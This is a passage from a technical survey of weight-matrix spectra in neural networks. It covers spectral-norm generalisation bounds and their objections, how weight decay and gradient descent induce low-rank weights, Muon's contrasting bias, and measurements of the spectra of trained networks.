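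In another experiment they fitted networks to an isolated spike, which contains all frequencies equally, while limiting the size of every weight. A tighter limit kept the networks from fitting the high frequencies. This is more direct evidence than the rising norms, because the experimenters set the limit. But limiting individual weights restricts the singular values only indirectly.

### Capacity and the 2017 margin bounds

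A smooth function can still be wrong on new data. Generalisation bounds give an upper limit on the gap between a network's error on its training examples and its error on new examples from the same source. The gap can be large if the network comes from a class of functions so varied that one of them would fit the training examples however they were labelled.

Rademacher complexity measures this variety. Assign a random label εᵢ of +1 or −1 to each of n inputs xᵢ, find the function g in the class that matches the labels best, and average the result over all random labellings:

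average over ε of the largest value of (1/n) Σ εᵢ g(xᵢ).

For functions with values between −1 and 1, the result is 1 if the class can match every labelling, and close to 0 if it can match random labels only slightly better than chance. "Capacity" in these theorems means how well the class can match random labels, and the class usually consists of all networks whose norms are within certain limits. Unlike effective capacity, this measure also includes networks that training would never reach.

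The best-known bound of this type comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. It uses the margin, the gap between the network's score for the correct label and its highest score for any other. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of n training examples, every ReLU network and every γ > 0 satisfy

error ≤ m(γ) + Õ( ‖X‖R ln(W)/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ).

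Here "error" is the probability of a wrong label on a new example, and m(γ) is the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ. The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. R is the network's spectral complexity,

R = s₁s₂⋯s_L × [ Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) ]^(3/2).

The factors have the following meanings:

- ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. If every input has length B, the main term becomes BR ln(W)/(γ√n), and halving it takes about four times as many examples.
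- The product s₁s₂⋯s_L is the bound on the Lipschitz constant.
- bᵢ measures how far layer i is from a reference matrix chosen before training, usually zero, or the identity for residual networks. After subtracting the reference matrix, take the length of each row, which holds one unit's incoming weights, and add up the lengths.
- W is the largest number of units in any layer or of inputs. It appears only inside a logarithm.

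When the reference matrix is zero, the ratio bᵢ/sᵢ for a layer with h units ranges from 1, when only one unit has nonzero weights, to h, when the matrix is a rotation. The ratio is at most √(h × stable rank), so small spectral norms and low stable rank both help make the bound smaller.

Margins have to be normalised before they can be compared across networks. Multiplying the last weight matrix by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 without changing any predicted label. It also multiplies R by 10, so the ratio R/γ in the bound stays the same. Bartlett and colleagues divide each margin by R‖X‖/n. This normalisation was needed for the margins to clearly separate a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels.

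The proof counts the networks needed to approximate every network in the class on the training inputs. Each later layer multiplies an approximation error from an early layer by at most that later layer's spectral norm, so the bound contains the product of the spectral norms.

### The PAC-Bayes version

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar result by adding noise to the weights. PAC-Bayes theorems give an upper bound on the error of a randomly perturbed network. If a network tolerates a lot of noise, its weights can be described less precisely, which takes fewer bits and makes the bound smaller.

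The first step limits how much a perturbation can change the output. Suppose all inputs have length at most B, and add to each matrix Wᵢ a matrix with spectral norm uᵢ ≤ sᵢ/L. The output then moves by at most

eB · s₁s₂⋯s_L · Σᵢ uᵢ/sᵢ,

where e is about 2.72. The second step rescales the layers so that they all have the same spectral norm β. This leaves the function unchanged, because multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number and dividing another by it has no net effect. The third step chooses the most noise that keeps the output within γ/4 of its original value. Its standard deviation is proportional to γ/(LBβ^(L−1)√(h ln(Lh))), where h is the largest number of units in a layer. The cost of describing the weights at this precision is the sum of their squares divided by twice the noise variance. Substituting this cost into the PAC-Bayes theorem gives

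error ≤ m(γ) + O( √( [B²L²h ln(Lh) · (s₁s₂⋯s_L)² · Σᵢ rᵢ + ln(Ln/δ)] / (γ²n) ) ),

where rᵢ is the stable rank of layer i. "Capacity" here amounts to the information needed to specify the weights precisely enough to preserve the margins.

The penalties described earlier affect both spectral factors. For three layers that each have singular values 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.1, the squared product of the spectral norms times the sum of the stable ranks is about 15,560. Capping every singular value at 1 raises the stable ranks but lowers this total to 6.8, because the product of the norms falls from 64 to 1. The bound improves by a smaller factor, since it uses the square root of the total and capping also shrinks the margins.

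Stable rank matters more once the spectral norms are controlled. Older bounds based on the number of parameters scale as √(L²h²/n). Neyshabur and colleagues calculate that, even in the most favourable case, their bound is smaller than these only if the stable rank is well below h/L, which is 100 for ten layers of 1,000 units. An orthogonality penalty that brought every singular value to 1 would make the product of spectral norms 1 but the stable rank 1,000, so their bound would be no better than one based on the number of parameters.

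They also acknowledge that the final version of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues is never worse than their own PAC-Bayes bound. The main advantage of the PAC-Bayes bound is its simpler proof.

### Two objections

The first objection is that the bounds can be too large to be informative. Consider a network with ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, and inputs whose norm equals the margin γ. The product of the spectral norms is 1,024. Even if every ratio bᵢ/sᵢ is at its minimum of 1, the sum in R contributes another factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. With 60,000 training examples, the main term is about 132, before constants and logarithms. An error probability can never exceed 1, so a bound of 132 is vacuous. It would take more than a billion examples to bring the term below 1.

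Capping all the spectral norms at 1 would reduce the term from 132 to 0.13 if the margins did not shrink. But this figure assumes one active unit per layer. If the ratios bᵢ/sᵢ are 30, the term is 3.9 and the bound is vacuous again.

*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) describes the earlier norm-based bounds as "largely vacuous by large margins". Some other bounds do fall below 1 for deep networks, but according to *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019), these apply to compressed, randomly perturbed or otherwise modified versions of the trained network.

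A bound that is too large can still be useful if it rises and falls with the true error, but Nagarajan and Kolter found that the spectral bounds can rise as the error falls. They trained five-layer networks on different numbers n of handwritten digits, always until 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and both 2017 bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data cuts the test error by a factor of 2.7 and raises the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. These results are for a batch size of 1, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

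*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considers one possible cause, that the margins of deep networks are distorted only around their training data, but reports no strong evidence for it.

The second objection is that both 2017 proofs rely on uniform convergence, which requires the training error and the true error to be close for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case in which this must fail, even if the class contains only functions that training produces.

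Their example is a linear classifier with labels +1 and −1. A few coordinates of each input carry the label, and a huge number contain random noise. Training starts from zero weights and adds each training input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. On a new input, the informative coordinates contribute 4 to the score for the correct label. The new noise is unrelated to the noise stored in the weights, so it contributes almost nothing, and the classifier is nearly always right.

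On a training input, the stored copy of its own noise adds about 32 to the score. If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training input but the labels are kept, the score becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. Reversed noise is exactly as likely as the original, so the altered data set is as typical a sample as the training set. A uniform convergence bound has to cover nearly all typical samples, including altered ones like this. The measured error on these altered samples is 100 per cent and the true error is close to zero, so any such bound must be close to 1.

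They found the same behaviour in a two-layer ReLU network trained to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them. They conjecture that deep networks often learn a function that is simple at large scale but has tiny distortions near the training points. The distortions hardly affect the test error, but they add to the complexity that a uniform convergence bound must include.

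The theorem covers only bounds that limit the difference between the two errors in both directions, but nearly all existing bounds of this kind do. Nagarajan and Kolter also state that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. This exception matters for spectral penalties because a fixed cap on each layer's spectral norm would stop the product of these norms from growing with the size of the training set, though the network would still have to reach a useful margin under the cap.

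### Bounds that adapt to a trained transformer's spectrum

Newer bounds use more of the spectrum than its largest value. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, describe each matrix by the sum

S_p = σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …

for some p between 0 and 2. At p = 2 this is the squared Frobenius norm, at p = 1 it is the nuclear norm, and at p = 0 it is the rank. For singular values of 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.1, the three results are 20.26, 6.6 and 4.

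The method extends one that Ledent and colleagues developed for simpler networks. It splits the spectrum at a threshold τ. At most S_p/τ^p singular values can exceed τ, so the part of the matrix above the threshold has low rank and few free parameters. The part below has a small Frobenius norm. Raising τ reduces the complexity of the first part and increases that of the second, and the proof uses the τ that balances the two.

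For a transformer with L layers, token vectors of length N, T tokens per input and n training examples, each weight matrix adds a term proportional to

√(log(nT)/n) · S_p^(1/(p+2)) · C^(Lp/(p+2)) · L^(p/(p+2)) · N^((p+1)/(p+2)).

C depends on the Lipschitz constant of the nonlinear function and on the limits on the layers' spectral norms. With a small extra term, the theorem holds for all values of p at once, so researchers can measure the spectrum after training and pick the best p for each matrix.

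At p = 0 the exponent of C is zero, so the total no longer grows exponentially with depth. For matrices of rank r, it scales as √(rLN). An earlier transformer bound by Edelman and colleagues scales in the worst case as C^L·L^(3/2)·√(rN). With twelve layers and C = 2, the new expression is smaller by a factor of about 49,000.

This is a large improvement on a very loose bound, but the result is still not tight. Sakai and Imaizumi write that the absolute values of the bounds are "likely to be numerically vacuous" for the small published versions of the language model BERT that they examined. They did not compare the bounds with measured generalisation gaps, because the models were published without the necessary training losses. They compared only how the main factors in the bounds grow with depth and width, and theirs grew more slowly than those of Edelman and colleagues.

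The adaptive part of the theorem also had no visible effect in this test. The best choice was p = 0 for every matrix in every model, partly because the matrices in each attention head cannot have a rank above 64. At p = 0 the main factor depends on exact rank and ignores how fast the singular values decay. For full-rank matrices this factor is N√L, so, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound can fall below 1 only if n is larger than LN², which is close to a parameter count. With 12 layers and vectors of length 768, LN² is about 7 million examples.

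The theorem covers a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer and no residual connections. The transformer shortens any token vector longer than 1 to length 1, instead of using the usual normalisation layers.

The choice of penalty also depends on the bound. Capping large singular values lowers the product in the 2017 bounds, but it doesn't change the rank, so the main factor of the 2026 bound at p = 0 stays the same. Soft-thresholding can lower that factor by setting small singular values to zero.

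### What an upper bound justifies

Even a loose upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant guarantees that small enough changes to an input leave its label unchanged, and a tighter bound extends the guarantee to larger changes. If the constant is at most K, the difference between two of the network's scores changes by at most √2·K times the size of the input change. An example with margin γ therefore keeps its label under any change smaller than γ/(√2·K). With K = 1 and γ = 1.41, this covers every change of length less than about 1.

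A generalisation bound below 1 gives a similar guarantee about the error rate. But neither kind of bound can show that a change to the weights improved the network. For example, a linear network with layers diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) computes the same function as one with two identity matrices. A penalty on the squared spectral norms is smaller for the identity matrices, and switching to them lowers the product of the spectral norms from 100 to 1, but the error on any data set stays the same.

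The true error can rise while the bound falls. If a penalty lowers a bound from 40 to 2, both values are above 1 and so are compatible with any error rate. Even when a bound falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the error may have risen from 0.05 to 0.10, for example because the penalised network no longer fits a pattern that also holds in new data. Experiments with held-out data are needed to determine whether a penalty reduces the error.

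## Theorems on when training leads to low-rank weights

Training can lower the rank of a network's weights even without an added penalty on their singular values. Weight decay has this effect wherever a network multiplies two weight matrices directly. Gradient descent from small initial weights can lower the rank without weight decay. Most of the proofs cover simplified networks. The effect also depends on the optimiser, and it disappears under an idealised version of Muon.

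### Weight decay on a product of two matrices

Weight decay on a single matrix shrinks every singular value by the same proportion. Suppose instead that the network uses only the product W = AB, while weight decay acts on A and B separately. In the smallest case, a and b are positive numbers with product w, and the penalty, leaving out its strength λ, is ½(a² + b²). Since (a − b)² cannot be negative,

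½(a² + b²) ≥ ab = w,

with equality when a = b = √w. For w = 4, the factors 2 and 2 cost 4, while the factors 4 and 1 cost 8.5. The cheapest factors therefore cost w, whereas weight decay on w itself would cost ½w². The difference matters most near zero. Lowering w from 0.1 to 0 saves 0.1 with two factors and only 0.005 with one.

The same holds for matrices. Let W have singular values σᵢ with output directions uᵢ and input directions vᵢ. Then

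σᵢ = uᵢᵀABvᵢ ≤ ‖Aᵀuᵢ‖·‖Bvᵢ‖ ≤ ½(‖Aᵀuᵢ‖² + ‖Bvᵢ‖²).

Summing these inequalities over i gives the nuclear norm of W on the left and at most ½(‖A‖²_F + ‖B‖²_F) on the right, because the uᵢ are orthonormal, as are the vᵢ. The two sides are equal when A has columns √σᵢuᵢ and B has rows √σᵢvᵢᵀ. The least total weight decay on A and B is therefore the nuclear norm of W.

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proved that weight decay moves the factors toward those with the smallest penalty for their product, even if training does not start there. When A and B are single numbers a and b, the gradient of the loss changes a² and b² at the same rate and so leaves a² − b² unchanged. Weight decay shrinks this difference exponentially, and once it is zero the penalty equals the nuclear norm. The matrix version holds for any differentiable loss under gradient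 flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, as long as the weights stay bounded. The local minima also match those of the loss with a nuclear norm penalty on W, if W is limited to ranks that the product AB can reach.

Exponential decay can still be slow. Each step multiplies the difference by about 1 − 2ηλ, so if ηλ is 0.0001, the difference takes about 35,000 steps to shrink a thousandfold.

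Kobayashi and colleagues also worked out the result of training a two-layer linear network with squared error and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Without weight decay, the network would learn some target matrix exactly. If the target has singular values 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.1, and λ is 0.3, weight decay soft-thresholds them to 3.7, 1.7, 0.2 and 0 in the product AB. A single matrix trained with the same weight decay would have singular values 3.08, 1.54, 0.38 and 0.08, and so keep its full rank. This is one explanation for the lower effective rank that Yunis and colleagues found in networks trained with weight decay.

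### Where networks contain such products

Attention layers contain two of these products. The score for tokens x and y is (W_Q x)·(W_K y), which equals xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y, so it depends on the query and key matrices only through their product. Each attention head also multiplies its value matrix by a projection matrix, with no nonlinear step in between. Weight decay on these four matrices therefore acts on the two products much like the penalty that Andriianov and colleagues apply to each weight matrix directly.

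The theorem assumes gradient flow, but Kobayashi and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they trained a two-layer transformer with AdamW on a small recall task. The penalty approached the nuclear norm, and did so faster under stronger weight decay, while the rank of the products fell. Stronger decay on the attention matrices also lowered the rank of the products in a 125-million-parameter language model and a vision transformer, though too much decay slightly worsened the language model.

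The identity does not cover two layers with a ReLU between them, because their matrices do not combine into one product. It also does not apply unchanged to transformers that rescale their query and key vectors to a fixed size, because the attention scores then depend on more than the product of the query and key matrices.

In a quadratic network, weight decay on the weight matrix W is exactly a nuclear norm penalty on S = WᵀW throughout training. The network squares the output of each hidden unit and adds up the results, so its output is Σⱼ(wⱼ·x)² = xᵀSx. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared entries of W, which equals the trace of S. The trace is also the nuclear norm of S, because S has no negative eigenvalues.

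Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, used this match to calculate what quadratic networks learn from noisy data. The inputs are Gaussian, and another quadratic network generates the labels. The learned spectrum is a soft-thresholded version of the true spectrum plus noise, so weight decay removes directions where noise outweighs signal. If the true eigenvalues follow a power law, well-chosen weight decay makes the error fall with more data as fast as any method could. With too little weight decay, the network fits the noise, and its error can rise as data is added. Some of these calculations go beyond the range in which the underlying equations have been proved, but they closely matched simulations.

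### Why gradient descent learns large singular directions first

Deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices with no nonlinear steps, can favour low rank even without weight decay. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the two-layer case. Let s be one singular value of the target matrix and u = ab the network's current value in that direction. Under gradient flow, a grows at the rate b(s − u) and b at the rate a(s − u). If a and b start equal, this gives

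du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is small, it grows roughly as e^(2st), so directions with a large s grow much faster. Suppose the target again has singular values 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.1, and every u starts at 0.001. The network reaches half of each value at times 1.04, 1.90, 6.21 and 23.0 respectively. At time 3 its singular values are about 4.00, 1.98, 0.02 and 0.002, so it behaves like a matrix of rank two. A single weight matrix would instead follow du/dt = s − u and reach half of every target value at about time 0.69.

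The solution assumes linear layers, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and small initial weights whose singular directions already match the target's. In simulations of linear networks, small random initial weights gave nearly the same curves. A nonlinear network behaved similarly on the one task that Saxe and colleagues tried.

Given enough time, this network learns all four directions, so the final matrix has low rank only if training stops early or more than one solution fits the data. The standard example of the second case is matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table.

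Depth strengthens the preference for low rank. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) showed that, for a product of N matrices, each singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/N) multiplied by the component of the loss gradient in its singular direction. When that component is equal for singular values of 1 and 0.01, both change equally fast with one matrix, but the larger changes 100 times as fast with two matrices, 464 times with three and 1,000 times with four. The ratio approaches 10,000 as more matrices are added.

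They tested this by completing 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. When few entries were known, products of three or four matrices recovered the rest much better than products of two. Gunasekar and colleagues had conjectured that gradient descent on two factors finds the completion with the smallest nuclear norm. It did when many entries were known, but when few were known it found completions with a larger nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than that one.

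### Norms that grow while the rank falls

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives a matrix-completion problem in which low rank and small norms conflict. The 2×2 matrix has rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is missing. At x = 0, both singular values are 1, and the nuclear norm and effective rank are both 2. At x = 10, the singular values are about 10.10 and 0.10, so the nuclear norm rises to 10.2 while the effective rank falls to 1.06. The nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms are all smallest at x = 0, but the effective rank approaches 1 only as x goes to infinity.

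Gradient flow on a product of two or more matrices can send the unknown entry x to infinity. The product's singular values shrink more slowly the smaller they get, so they never reach zero in finite time, and the determinant keeps its initial sign. But every exact solution has determinant −1. If the determinant starts positive, w₁₁w₂₂ must stay larger than w₁₂w₂₁, where wᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j. As training fits the three known entries, w₁₂w₂₁ approaches 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0, so w₁₁, which is x, must grow without limit. For example, when w₂₂ is 0.01, w₁₁ must be above about 100.

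The proof requires gradient flow and balanced initial weights, which means that neighbouring layers have the same singular values and that each layer's output directions are the next layer's input directions. The determinant starts positive with probability one half under common random initialisations. If the known zero entry is instead slightly different from zero, the norms can level off, though still far above their minimum.

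No norm penalty can reproduce this behaviour, since any such penalty would eventually stop x from growing, as would weight decay on the factors. Gradient descent's bias toward low rank is therefore separate from the nuclear norm penalty that weight decay creates, and here the two favour opposite solutions.

### Stationary points under weight decay

Both effects so far rely on matrices that the network multiplies directly. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2026), in *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks*, also cover ReLU networks. They study stationary points, where the gradient of the loss and the pull of weight decay cancel. At such a point every weight matrix satisfies

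λW = −(gradient of the loss with respect to W).

For a deep linear network with one output, the right-hand side is a column vector times a row vector, which has rank one, so every weight matrix must also have rank one. With ten outputs, the same argument would allow a rank up to ten.

For ReLU networks, they prove first that all K layers have the same Frobenius norm, and then that

(1/K) Σₖ 1/√rₖ ≥ √λ · L^(−1/4 − 1/(2K)),

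where rₖ is the stable rank of layer k and L is the training loss without the penalty. (They use the name "stable rank" for √rₖ.) The penalty depends on the Frobenius norms, but the spectral norms limit how large the output can get. A network therefore gets the most output for a given penalty from layers with one dominant direction.

The theorem applies to a narrower setting than ordinary training. The network must be a binary classifier trained with the logistic loss, and its weights must be exactly at a nonzero stationary point. If λ is too large, the only global minimum has all weights equal to zero. The theorem does not cover networks with residual connections or normalisation layers.

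The bound can also be weak. With three layers, λ = 0.01 and a training loss of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.26. If all layers had the same stable rank, that rank could be at most about 15. With λ = 0.0001 and the same loss, the limit rises to about 1,470, which is more than the maximum possible stable rank of a layer with 1,000 units. And because the bound concerns an average, one rank-one layer out of three satisfies it in the first case, whatever the stable ranks of the other two.

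In a small experiment, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units on labels from a rapidly oscillating function. Stronger weight decay lowered the stable ranks on average, even in networks that misclassified many of the training points, so low rank does not show that a network has learned the pattern in its data.

Earlier theorems have similar conclusions but different restrictions. Ji and Telgarsky showed in 2019 that the layers of deep linear classifiers approach rank one even without weight decay, if the classes are linearly separable. Timor, Vardi and Shamir covered ReLU networks in 2023, but only those that fit the data with the smallest possible total norm, and their bound is weak unless the network is very deep. If a three-layer network can fit the data with layers whose Frobenius norms are at most 10, their lower bound on the average of 1/√rₖ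 is 0.32 for six layers and 0.79 for thirty.

| Result | Layers | Weight decay | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues | Linear | No | Small initial weights aligned with the target |
| Arora and colleagues; Razin and Cohen | Linear | No | Gradient flow, balanced initial weights |
| Ji and Telgarsky | Linear | No | Linearly separable classes |
| Timor and colleagues | ReLU | Smallest-norm solution | Great depth |
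| Kobayashi and colleagues | Any network that uses a product AB | Yes | Gradient flow, bounded weights |
| Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori | Linear or ReLU | Yes | Exact nonzero stationary point, two classes |

### Idealised Muon learns all directions at once

Muon changes the order in which a network learns singular directions. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analyse an idealised version called Spectral GD, which replaces each gradient with its exact polar factor and uses no momentum. Under Spectral GD, the singular values of both weight matrices in the two-layer linear network grow at the same constant rate in every direction. Each singular value of their product grows as t² until it reaches its target s at time √s, so the directions with the smallest targets finish first. They credit this result to *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*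 (2025).

The table gives the time each direction takes to grow from 0.001 to half its target. Time has a different scale for each optimiser, so times can only be compared within a column.

| Target singular value | Gradient descent, one matrix | Gradient descent, two factors | Spectral GD, two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 1.04 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 6.21 | 0.47 |
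| 0.1 | 0.68 | 23.0 | 0.19 |

If training with Spectral GD stops at time 1, the singular values are about 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.1. These are the target's singular values capped at 1, and their effective rank is higher than the target's. Stopping gradient descent early instead gives a lower effective rank than the target's.

Dragutinović and colleagues argue that this loss of simplicity bias can harm generalisation. They built a linear network to translate four items from any of seven input formats into any of seven output formats, but trained it on only 14 of the 49 pairings. All pairings shared one 64×64 hidden layer. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the hidden layer reached approximately rank four and the network gave correct answers for the unseen pairings. With spectral GD, the network fitted the training pairings perfectly but failed on the unseen ones, and its hidden layer had a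 much higher effective rank.

They saw a similar difference in a two-layer transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of different sizes. After training on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, the network trained with gradient descent could also count in steps of −2, but the one trained with Muon was poor at this.

Learning everything at once can also be an advantage. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* reports that, on data with rare and common classes, Muon had a lower loss on the worst class early in training. In the paper's linear model, however, all the optimisers eventually reached the same solution.

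Dragutinović and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits with a single extra pixel that also indicated the label. Gradient descent relied on this pixel less than Muon did when the pixel was faint, but more when it was bright. They did not test large models, which nobody yet knows how to train stably with plain gradient descent.

Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026), in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, reject the idea that Muon itself has a nuclear norm bias. An AI system wrote nearly all of the paper, and the three researchers inspected its theorems and experiment logs. Among matrices with the same Frobenius norm, the nuclear norm is smallest when one singular value dominates, whereas the state they single out for Muon in their analysis has equal nonzero singular values. In their experiments on recovering a matrix from partial measurements, Muon's solutions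 did not match those with the smallest nuclear norm.

However, Muon does not always make the singular values more equal. In their model of what happens after the loss reaches zero, the singular values shrink at rates that depend on the data. For example, the ratio between singular values of 4 and 2 moves closer to 1 only if the larger one shrinks more than twice as fast.

### Margins under idealised and practical Muon

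Muon's bias also affects which classifier it learns. If a linear classifier can separate the training examples, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so only their direction settles. Gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest margin for a given Frobenius norm. Fan and colleagues proved in 2025 that idealised Muon approaches the largest margin for a given spectral norm.

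*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) illustrates the difference with a single training example, the matrix diag(2, 1). The score of a diagonal weight matrix is 2w₁₁ + w₂₂. For a fixed Frobenius norm, the score is largest when w₁₁ is twice w₂₂, which gives a stable rank of 1.25. For a fixed spectral norm, it is largest when w₁₁ and w₂₂ are equal, which gives a stable rank of 2. Maximising the spectral margin therefore gives the flatter spectrum.

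They prove that practical Muon ends up at the Frobenius solution. Before its Newton–Schulz steps, Muon divides the momentum matrix by its Frobenius norm plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁷, to avoid dividing by zero. Late in training the gradient becomes much smaller than ε, so the matrix stays tiny after the division. Each Newton–Schulz step then only multiplies the matrix by 3.4445, and five steps multiply it by about 485. The update is therefore proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent.

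Removing ε does not restore the spectral margin. With one example and the usual five Newton–Schulz steps, w₁₁ ends up between 0.56 and 0.75 times w₂₂, which matches neither solution. Wu and colleagues recover the spectral margin by increasing the number of steps as training goes on. Their schedule for the slower cubic polynomial needs 35 steps per update after 1,000 updates and 69 after a million.

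These theorems apply to linear classifiers trained on all their data at every step, in the limit of infinite training time. With ε at 10⁻⁷, the gradient must become extremely small before the change occurs, and it is an open question whether large networks ever reach that stage.

### Why flat updates do not penalise the weights

Controlling the spectrum of the updates, as Muon does, is different from penalising the spectrum of the weights. A nuclear norm step lowers the singular values of the weights, but a Muon step can raise them, because its directions come from the loss. For example, weights with singular values 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.1 have a stable rank of 1.27, and a nuclear norm step of 0.1 lowers it slightly. If increasing all four singular values lowers the loss, a Muon step of the same size changes them to 4.1, 2.1, 0.6 and 0.2, which raises the stable rank to 1.29.

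Muon also changes how weight decay affects a product of two matrices. Under Muon, weight decay limits each matrix's spectral norm to 1/λ, which is 3.33 for λ = 0.3. Two factors with spectral norms of 2 can produce the target values 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.1, so the limit has no effect and the product can keep all four values. Under gradient descent, the same λ lowers all four and reduces the smallest to zero.

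## Measurements of the spectra of trained networks

Researchers usually find that the effective rank of an ordinary network's weights falls during training, and falls further under stronger weight decay. Spectral norms predict test error poorly. In a comparison of more than 2,000 networks, those with larger spectral norms tended to do better on new data. The researchers observed these spectra rather than setting them directly, so their results show which spectra accompany good performance but not which ones cause it.

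### Four networks tracked through training

Yunis and colleagues computed the singular values of weight matrices throughout the training of four networks, mostly with settings from earlier work:

- VGG-16, a convolutional network, sorted small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 data set).
- A UNet generated images of handwritten digits.
- An LSTM, which processes a sequence one step at a time, transcribed speech.
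- A 12-layer transformer predicted text from Wikipedia.

In all four, the largest singular values grew disproportionately, much as in the theory of deep linear networks. The effective rank of nearly every matrix fell, though by different amounts in different layers. (The measure they plotted, entropy divided by rank, falls whenever the effective rank of a full-rank matrix falls.)

To check how much the small singular values contribute, they also set the smaller half to zero in every matrix except the last layer's, at each stage of training. Without retraining, the loss stayed close to that of the full network. Keeping only the smaller half gave a worse approximation. The loss of the trained networks therefore depended little on the directions with small singular values, but this does not show that removing those directions during training would improve the networks.

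Deleting individual weights gave a similar result. Yunis and colleagues found that keeping only the largest 5 per cent of VGG-16's weights preserved the top singular directions, while deleting the same share of each layer at random destroyed them. They then reset the remaining weights in both versions to their values from early in training and resumed training without the deleted weights. The randomly pruned network ended with a much higher loss.

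### Stronger weight decay, lower rank

Yunis and colleagues then varied only the weight decay coefficient, from 0 to 0.1 for VGG-16 and from 0 to 10 for the other networks. Stronger decay lowered the effective rank in all four networks. Too much decay shrank all the singular values towards zero.

They suggest informally that the top directions reduce the loss most, while weight decay penalises every squared singular value, so the best trade-off is to keep the top directions and drop the rest. This reasoning isn't a proof, but unlike the theorems about products of two matrices, it also applies to layers with a nonlinear step between them.

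Networks with strong weight decay could still reach a low training loss, and removing the smaller half of their singular values did less harm. Yunis and colleagues do not conclude that lower rank always means better generalisation, because nobody knows the minimum rank a given task needs.

In their smallest experiment, they trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, using 30 per cent of the possible examples. With a weight decay coefficient of 1, the network grokked, and the effective rank of its matrices dropped at the same time as its error on unseen examples. Without weight decay, neither dropped during the run.

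When trained on 90 per cent of the examples without weight decay, the network generalised and again reached a low effective rank. But many of its singular values were above 1, and both its largest singular value and its Frobenius norm were higher than the grokked network's, the latter by a wide margin. Judged by norms, it is far more complex than the grokked network, although both solve the task.

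The low rank in this experiment may simply reflect the task. Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks can solve modular addition with a small number of waves, which needs only a few directions. Yunis and colleagues accept that high-rank solutions might generalise on other tasks.

### Layers do not align as the theory assumes

The exact solutions for deep linear networks assume that each layer's output directions match the next layer's input directions. Yunis and colleagues tested this by taking the absolute dot product of corresponding pairs of directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for perpendicular directions. It averages about 0.03 for two random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of their transformer.

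The layers of the four networks were not aligned at the start of training. Weak alignment soon appeared among the top directions, but it became more diffuse with time. The theory correctly predicts the falling rank, but these networks violate its alignment assumption, so the mechanism may differ from the one in the proofs.

The transformer fits the theory better in two respects. Its query and key matrices, which the network multiplies directly, aligned more than other pairs. Very strong weight decay also aligned the top directions of its neighbouring layers, even across nonlinear steps, but did not do this in the other three networks.

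### True labels and random labels

To compare learning with memorising, Yunis and colleagues trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones, using the same constant learning rate and no weight decay. Both networks fitted their training examples perfectly, but the middle layers of the network trained on true labels had a much lower effective rank. Those layers also stayed aligned, while those of the network trained on random labels aligned only temporarily.

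A likely reason is that pictures of the same class share features, which a few directions can capture. Random labels have no such pattern, so the network has to store the examples separately.

This comparison cannot show whether lower rank improves generalisation, because the labels determined both the second network's rank and its test error. Nothing in the training data helps to predict the random label of a new picture, so that network would have failed on new pictures at any rank.

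Bartlett and colleagues had made a similar comparison with spectral norms in 2017. They trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, without regularisation. The product of its spectral norms was larger when the labels were random than when they were true, and it rose along with the gap between test and training error. The Frobenius norm did not track the gap. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed the growth.

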